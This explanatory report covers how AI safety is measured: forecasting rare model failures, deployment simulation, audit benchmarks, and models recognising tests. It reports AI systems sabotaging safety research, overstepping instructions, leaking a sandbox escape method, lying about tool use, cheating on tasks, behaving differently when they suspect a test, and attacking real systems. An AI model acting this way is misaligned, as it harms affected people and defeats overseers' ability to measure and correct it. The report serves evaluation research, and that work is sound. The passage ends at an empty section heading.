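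People may also give a safer model harder tasks, which can raise its overall failure rate. Suppose the old model fails on 0.1% of easy tasks and 2% of hard ones, and the new model halves both rates. If 5% of the old model's tasks are hard, it fails on about 0.2% of tasks overall. If people trust the new model enough to make half its tasks hard, it fails on about 0.5% overall, more than twice the old rate, even though it is safer on both kinds of task.

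### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026 because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs.

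Anthropic gave three reasons for the higher risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. It often solves problems in ways that users find harder to follow, so they may not catch a bad action in time. It is also useful with less supervision, so people give it more freedom and more powerful tools, which raises exposure.

The evidence that Mythos Preview has a lower failure rate is fairly good. In one test, models were placed partway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to consult. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases, the lowest rate in a comparison that included Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In another test, Anthropic took records of real coding sessions, cut them off just before a model had done something destructive, and let the models choose the next action. Mythos Preview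 was again less destructive than Opus 4.6, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which sessions Anthropic used.

A model can do better than others on nearly every average and still do worse in one unusual situation. This happened with Mythos Preview when outside testers placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. The set-up is artificial, since a model would normally have to start the sabotage itself.

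Incidents in Anthropic's own use of the model support the claim about risk. The company counted a few dozen significant ones, nearly all involving earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version, told to escape from a sandbox and notify the researcher, also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

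Anthropic attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use of the model, and partly to slightly worse behaviour of this kind in the earlier versions. The second cause is in some tension with its statement that even those versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. The tests may have missed part of the problem, because the incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic says are hard to imitate in its automated audits. A low rate in the audits was therefore weak evidence of a low rate in those sessions.

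Both of Anthropic's claims can still be true. If the failure rate fell to a fifth of its former level, risk would rise as long as exposure and severity together grew more than fivefold. Nobody can tell from the failure rates alone whether they did, and the *Alignment Risk Update* describes the overall risk in words, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Unlike the claim about alignment, which rests largely on measurements, the claim about risk is a reasoned judgement.

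Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, reject the comparison with a mountain guide. They argue that it makes the danger look like a choice, when people are more like passengers on a plane whose engine is the AI. Their objection concerns who bears the risk and does not change the arithmetic. But it matters for exposure, because developers and their customers decide how widely to use a model and how much freedom to give it, while some of the harm may fall on people who had no say.

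## Estimating rare failures by repeated sampling

A test that samples one response per query records only whether that response was good or bad. Two queries that both got good responses look the same, even if the model would fail on one once in 100 tries and on the other once in a billion. Several research groups now measure this difference and use it to estimate how often a model fails in ways too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

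### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The best-known method comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method ignores the average and follows how the highest values grow as the number of queries rises. It has five steps:

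1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 value and the tenth highest as roughly one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
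5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

Solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and so p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three standard distributions, almost regardless of the distribution the sample came from. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest score follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution, in which case log S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

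Suppose a tester has 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. Drawing the line through these two points, instead of fitting it to all ten, keeps the arithmetic short. The slope a is then about −5.68 and b is about −19.5.

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
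| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The first two rows are test data, and the rest are extrapolated. The same line implies that if the model answers 100,000 such queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is about 12%. Testing the 1,000 queries with one response to each would almost certainly find no failures. By the rule of three, finding none would be consistent with up to 300 failures in 100,000.

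### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely four Claude models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. A program can calculate that probability exactly from the model's word probabilities, without sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets.

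They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would make misaligned choices. They wrote multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and asked them under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of only the highest.

| What they forecast | Average error of the tail line | Average error of the bell curve |
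|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The tail line was too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

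The error in the fourth row is very small partly because, in many cases, the test set already contained a system prompt under which the model would probably make the misaligned choice, so the true maximum could not be much higher. In the other cases, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve. The test also used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does as an agent.

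The exact probability of one sentence is a crude measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest value already seen would stay the highest. However, the larger sets in this test had at most 10,000 queries.

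No forecast covered a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test set, because checking a forecast requires a test as large as the deployment. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold over longer extrapolations, but their results cannot confirm this.

### When the line bends or breaks

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and working out how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, which shallow measurements would not reveal, and this suggests that the method can fail in a similar way.

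Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked forecasts of one behaviour, beginning a reply with an offensive word, on real ChatGPT prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. For all eleven open models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the predicted one. Those forecasts used only 44 test prompts. With 5,000 test prompts, forecasts for four of five other scores, including a similar one for offensive words, were too high on average.

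Chance explains part of the error, since ten values do not fix a line very precisely. The tail may also curve. The most serious error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. If such queries make up a share ε of the total, the chance that none appears among m test queries but at least one appears among n deployment queries is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

If a kind of query makes up one in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 queries will include none of that kind and a deployment of 100,000 will include at least one. The line fitted to the test scores then describes only the common queries, and a better curve would not help, because none of the scores come from the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst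 cases in a large enough deployment.

They addressed this by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They trained small models so that extrapolating from a few queries would correctly predict the worst result from many. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that barely altered the model cut it by a factor of about three.

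### Estimating the risk of a single query

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a small one by brute-force sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* addresses this problem, starting with 10,000 responses from each of five open models to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model gives only its most likely response | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
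|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe in the middle column but not in the last one. Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge model that graded the replies. If it misclassified one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, a perfectly safe model would still appear to fail on about 63% of the requests.

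To avoid drawing 10,000 samples, the researchers used importance sampling. They made a less safe version of each model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse, sampled replies from that version, and corrected for the change. With k replies from the less safe version, the estimate is

risk = (1/k) × the sum of wᵢ × hᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if reply i is harmful and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the original model would write that exact reply, divided by the probability that the less safe version would.

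For example, suppose 50 of 500 replies from the less safe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 0.001, and the estimated risk is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would most likely have yielded no harmful ones.

If the less safe version differs too much from the original, a few replies with huge weights dominate the sum and make it unreliable. The researchers therefore blended the two models, or switched to the original partway through a reply, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

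The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to innocent questions, and it helped most when the behaviour was rarest. But 10,000 samples are too few to check the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

### Rewording and the worst of many queries

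A risk estimate for one phrasing of a request does not reliably predict the risk of the same request in other words. The same researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The rewording often changed the estimated risk by several powers of ten. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so the researchers also sampled 100 fresh replies to some of the riskiest rewordings. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 61% of these, compared with 11% of the originals.

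For a whole set of queries, they estimated the chance that the worst of n new ones has a risk above some level τ:

P(worst risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Here F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less. If 1% of queries have a risk above τ, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The researchers estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides. The formula also cannot predict risks above the highest one in the test set. If no test query is above τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero however large n is. Predicting higher risks requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line used by Jones and colleagues. Importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities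 needed to fit that line, so the two methods work well together.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another method from 2026 also uses a less safe variant, but extrapolates between models instead of reweighting replies. Before a language model picks the next token (a word or part of one), it gives every candidate a number called a logit, which determines the candidate's probability. The method mixes the logits of the two models at every step:

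mixed logit = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe

The replies come from the less safe variant at α = 0 and from the original model at α = 1. The tester measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count, then extends the trend to α = 1. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm tends to fall linearly as α rises. If the mixture complied 10% of the time at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, the forecast for the original model would be 0.01%.

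The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. It identified which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, although the less safe version described above was not carefully tuned. The 30-fold reduction applies to sorting requests into two groups and does not show that the estimated rates were equally accurate.

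The developers acknowledge that a tester needs a variant in which the behaviour is common, and that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere. A further objection is that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the original model uses one particular insult once in every 100,000 replies and another once in every million, while the less safe variant uses only the second. Mixing in the variant makes only the second insult more common, so the extrapolation would give a rate of about one in a million, roughly a tenth of the true rate.

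One proposed safeguard is to sample from the less safe variant but cap the ratio of its probability for any token to the original model's. Multiplying the caps over a reply limits how much more likely any failure can become. A cap of 2 on each of 100 tokens gives a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, which is too loose to be useful, so the cap would have to be tight except at the few tokens that matter. This method is closer to importance sampling, and nobody yet knows whether the straight-line trend would still hold.

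### Methods that need no less safe variant

Making a less safe variant usually requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. If one query in ten reaches a mild level of some behaviour, one in ten of those reaches a worse level, and so on for four levels, the worst level has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The tester only has to observe a series of one-in-ten events, rather than a one-in-10,000 event directly.

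Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated rare failures with as few as 200 evaluations, using only the models' replies. For two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the behaviour measured was writing far too much. They used another model to build an artificial distribution of prompts, and the estimates varied greatly with the choice of that model. They therefore present the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

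*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within individual replies. The method samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts computation towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry for the same purpose.

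No estimator is best for every use. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several estimators on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some often found no examples and returned zero, while others tended to overestimate the probability. An estimator that overestimates can be the better choice when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

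### Rare outputs and unfamiliar situations

| Approach | What the tester measures | How it reaches rarer failures | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Share of responses that fail | It does not | A representative test set |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest elicitation probabilities | Extends a line to more queries | The tail stays straight and the test set includes the riskiest kinds of query |
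| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Risk of each query | Reweights replies from a less safe version | The less safe version produces the same failures |
| Mixing two models | Compliance of the mixtures | Extends a line back to the original model | The trend holds and both models fail in the same way |

Unlike a plain average, these methods can distinguish among models that never failed in testing, and can use those results to forecast later failures. They cannot rule out a failure, and like the average, they assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries differ, and they note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Drawing test queries from real traffic, as OpenAI does in its Deployment Simulation, makes this assumption more likely to hold but does not guarantee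 it.

A failure can be rare because the model rarely produces it in a familiar situation, or because the situation rarely arises. Repeated sampling gives a much better estimate of how often a model fails in the situations a tester has included, but no estimate for situations nobody included. For example, a single sample would have been enough to reveal Claude Mythos 5.1's habit of guessing passwords at login screens, if someone had thought to build a login screen into the tests.

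Situations like that are more common when models work as agents, but nearly all the results come from single replies or multiple-choice answers. Importance sampling could in principle extend to longer exchanges, but the tester would also need to simulate realistically how users respond at each turn. For agents, the tester would also need to simulate the files, tools and error messages they encounter. A simulation that left out the circumstances leading to a failure would misstate the risk of that failure, however precise the estimate.

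## Whether test results match behaviour in deployment

The most direct check on a test is to compare its results with what the same model does after release. Outsiders can rarely do this, because users' conversations with a model are private. OpenAI has done it for several of its own models and published the results.

### Replaying real conversations

Most safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote, or real prompts that somebody chose because they were likely to cause trouble. Deployment Simulation instead starts from a random sample of real conversations with the previous model. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described the method:

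1. Pick a random user message from recent traffic and keep the conversation up to that point.
2. Discard the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grader model check each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
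5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

If 20 of 100,000 replayed replies misstate what a tool returned, the forecast for deployment is also 20 per 100,000. The forecast needs no adjustment for difficulty because the sample has roughly the same mix of easy and hard conversations as real traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

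The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real number of failures was 10, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

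A forecast can correlate highly with the outcome just by identifying which faults are common, because some are more than 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.88, calculated from the published rates. Using the old GPT-5.2 rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

| Fault | GPT-5.2's real rate per 100,000 replies | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
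|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Predicting what will change with a new model is a harder test of the simulation. For nine kinds of harmful content, the researchers compared it with Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

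Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. No model had produced any on the test prompts, so every model got the same perfect score. In real use, the rate rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though only to 2 in 100,000. When the researchers counted every change, however small, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's fault rates no better overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as it was in the previous model. It came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis slightly favoured the simulation, partly because it used 74 instead of 267.7 as GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, a data-entry error that the researchers found and corrected.

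Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only faults for which assuming no change was certain to be wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before release which faults those will be. The simulation can still give a useful warning, as it did for lying about tools, which became about three times as common.

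The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate, the forecast implied that the fault would almost disappear, but it tripled. Five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, so the largest errors made the model look better behaved than it was.

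To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any differences from its real fault rates came mainly from the replay, for instance from tools that behaved differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The rate of a typical fault also changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during deployment.

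### Failures rarer than the sample

The method cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

The search for new kinds of fault has a similar limit. The auditor found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers concluded, with 95% confidence, that no new fault occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. To reach this figure, they assumed that the auditor notices any fault that appears at least ten times. Their main evidence is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which the auditor would have caught before release. But calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, and one common fault is weak evidence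 of how well the auditor finds others.

A larger sample would not help with situations that arise only after release, such as those created by a new model's new tools. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for the imbalance, much as importance sampling does for single queries. They acknowledge that this would still miss failures that old conversations do not trigger. OpenAI recommends using the simulation alongside targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

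### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To check realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the model mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

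GPT-5.4's fault rates in replays of its own sessions were also close to its real rates. However, the original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path, which is likely when it commits a rare serious act.

### A fault that nobody was measuring

Realistic test data are little help if nobody measures the relevant fault. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

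OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the case, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but their instructions covered tone and style, not sycophancy. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Favourable user ratings persuaded the company to go ahead.

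The A/B tests used real users' conversations, so unrealistic prompts cannot explain the failure. But the tests measured users' approval, which flattery can raise even as it does harm. The people at greatest risk were also too few to change the average much. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated later that year, that would be 750,000 people. Even if all of them had given the update the lowest possible rating, the average would have fallen by at most 0.15% of the scale.

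Deployment Simulation has graders for two harms related to flattery, encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions. In GPT-5.4, encouraging emotional reliance was three times as common as forecast, and reinforcing delusions was 1.7 times as common. None of the 20 graders checks for flattery itself, so detecting a fault like GPT-4o's would depend largely on the auditor that searches for new faults.

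### Ordinary chats and a high-stakes audit

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to their publication in return for free use of OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat to compare models from different developers. They had 15 models reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned.

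Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an automated audit whose scenarios test for serious misconduct such as deception and undermining human oversight. The two rankings were almost identical, with 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Their Spearman correlation, which compares positions in a ranking, was 0.973. Even with only eleven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.99.

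The agreement is surprising because WildChat is so mundane. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of nothing but a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations and do not know which is right:

- **A broad safety signal.** Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave better when the stakes are high. WildChat would then be a useful guide to serious misconduct.
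- **Ordinary faults in both measures.** Petri's average may depend heavily on common failings, such as invented facts or poor judgement about what to refuse. The rankings would then agree because both measure everyday quality, and WildChat would reveal little about rare serious failures.

Researchers could start to separate these explanations by using Petri to rank the models only on serious misconduct, such as deceiving an overseer, instead of on its average score, and comparing that ranking with WildChat's. If the audit contained enough serious failures to rank the models reliably, close agreement would support the first explanation, and little or no agreement would support the second. Researchers could get stronger evidence by training a copy of a model to make fewer ordinary mistakes and measuring whether its serious misconduct also became rarer.

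Researchers should also compare models of similar age. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in both sets of scores. If newer models tend to do better on everything, the rankings would partly agree for that reason alone, even if ordinary and serious faults had separate causes.

The judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when Sheahan and Carroll repeated it with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They also had to use release dates to infer the names of some models in the published Petri results.

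WildChat was less reliable for specific faults than for overall scores. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models on each fault by their rate on WildChat and again by their rate in real use. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, compared with 0.973 for overall scores. In the study by Williams and colleagues, rates on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would show a fault less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

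Predictions were worst for the six faults most related to agents' work, which included lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The average error for these was about 37 times as large as for the other faults. A few very large errors probably explain much of that gap, because 95% of all predictions from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where people do much less agentic work than in a dedicated coding tool, so predictions from WildChat could be even less accurate for agents elsewhere.

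### Audit scores as evidence of progress

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the alignment problem "increasingly looks solvable". Earlier models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, had shown worrying faults. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gamed the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike cited the trend in Petri scores across later models as evidence of progress.

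What that trend shows depends on why Petri and WildChat agree. If both pick up a broad safety signal, better scores suggest that serious misconduct is also becoming less likely. But if they agree because ordinary faults dominate Petri's average, the trend mostly shows that models have become better everyday assistants.

As with Mythos Preview, better conduct does not guarantee lower risk. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concluded that alignment had improved on several measures, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike making a similar point: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

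### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Suppose a model recognises a share q of test cases, fails in a share a of those, and fails in a share b of the rest. Its failure rate on the test is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

If a model recognises 98% of test cases as tests, never fails in those, and fails in 5% of the others, its measured failure rate is 0.1%. In real use, where it rarely treats a case as a test, it would fail almost 5% of the time, about 50 times as often. If it recognised every test case, even a very large test would give no information about how often it fails in cases it doesn't treat as tests.

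Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real ones were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question and relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording, so these figures do not show that models recognise nearly every test while taking it. The researchers therefore also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while doing the tasks. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), it explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of transcripts, compared with 0.018% in real use. Nearly all the transcripts with such reasoning came from one test about sabotaging a safety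 evaluation, and eight of the 15 scheming tests produced none.

Making the test environment more realistic only partly prevents models from recognising tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a version of Petri that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this version than in ordinary Petri. They also could not reliably distinguish real deployment transcripts from real tasks run in the imitation. But when asked, they could still distinguish alignment tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves looked like tests.

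Tests of rare high-stakes cases are particularly hard to make look like real use. A replayed request for a recipe looks like any other, but a chance to disable a monitoring system looks like a test because an agent almost never gets one in ordinary work. For the same reason, a model might mistake a real chance for a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

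### How recognising a test changes conduct

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits and judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for better or worse. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the audit scores. Anthropic had already listed as a limitation in its August 2026 risk report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

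A small experiment suggests that telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task they could cheat on. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

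The results come from one task, and peralice calls them "very tentative". If they hold more widely, evaluation awareness can distort both failure rates and comparisons between models. Fable 5.1 cheated about 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the sentence, but about 7.6 times as often with it. A test that both models recognised would greatly exaggerate how much better Fable 5.2 behaves in real use.

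Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In recreations of the incident, the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. That belief does not fully explain its conduct, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

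The researchers advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Recognising a test can make a model's conduct better or worse, so a tester cannot correct a score simply by assuming the model will behave worse in real use.

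## Models with similar scores and different conduct

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In the company's broad safety audit, Mythos 5 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, then its latest Opus model. Anthropic later discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems during a test. When the company recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 did serious harm in about twice as many runs as Opus 4.8. The two models are therefore a good pair for checking whether similar trait scores mean similar conduct in rare high-stakes cases.

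### How Mythos 5 scored before release

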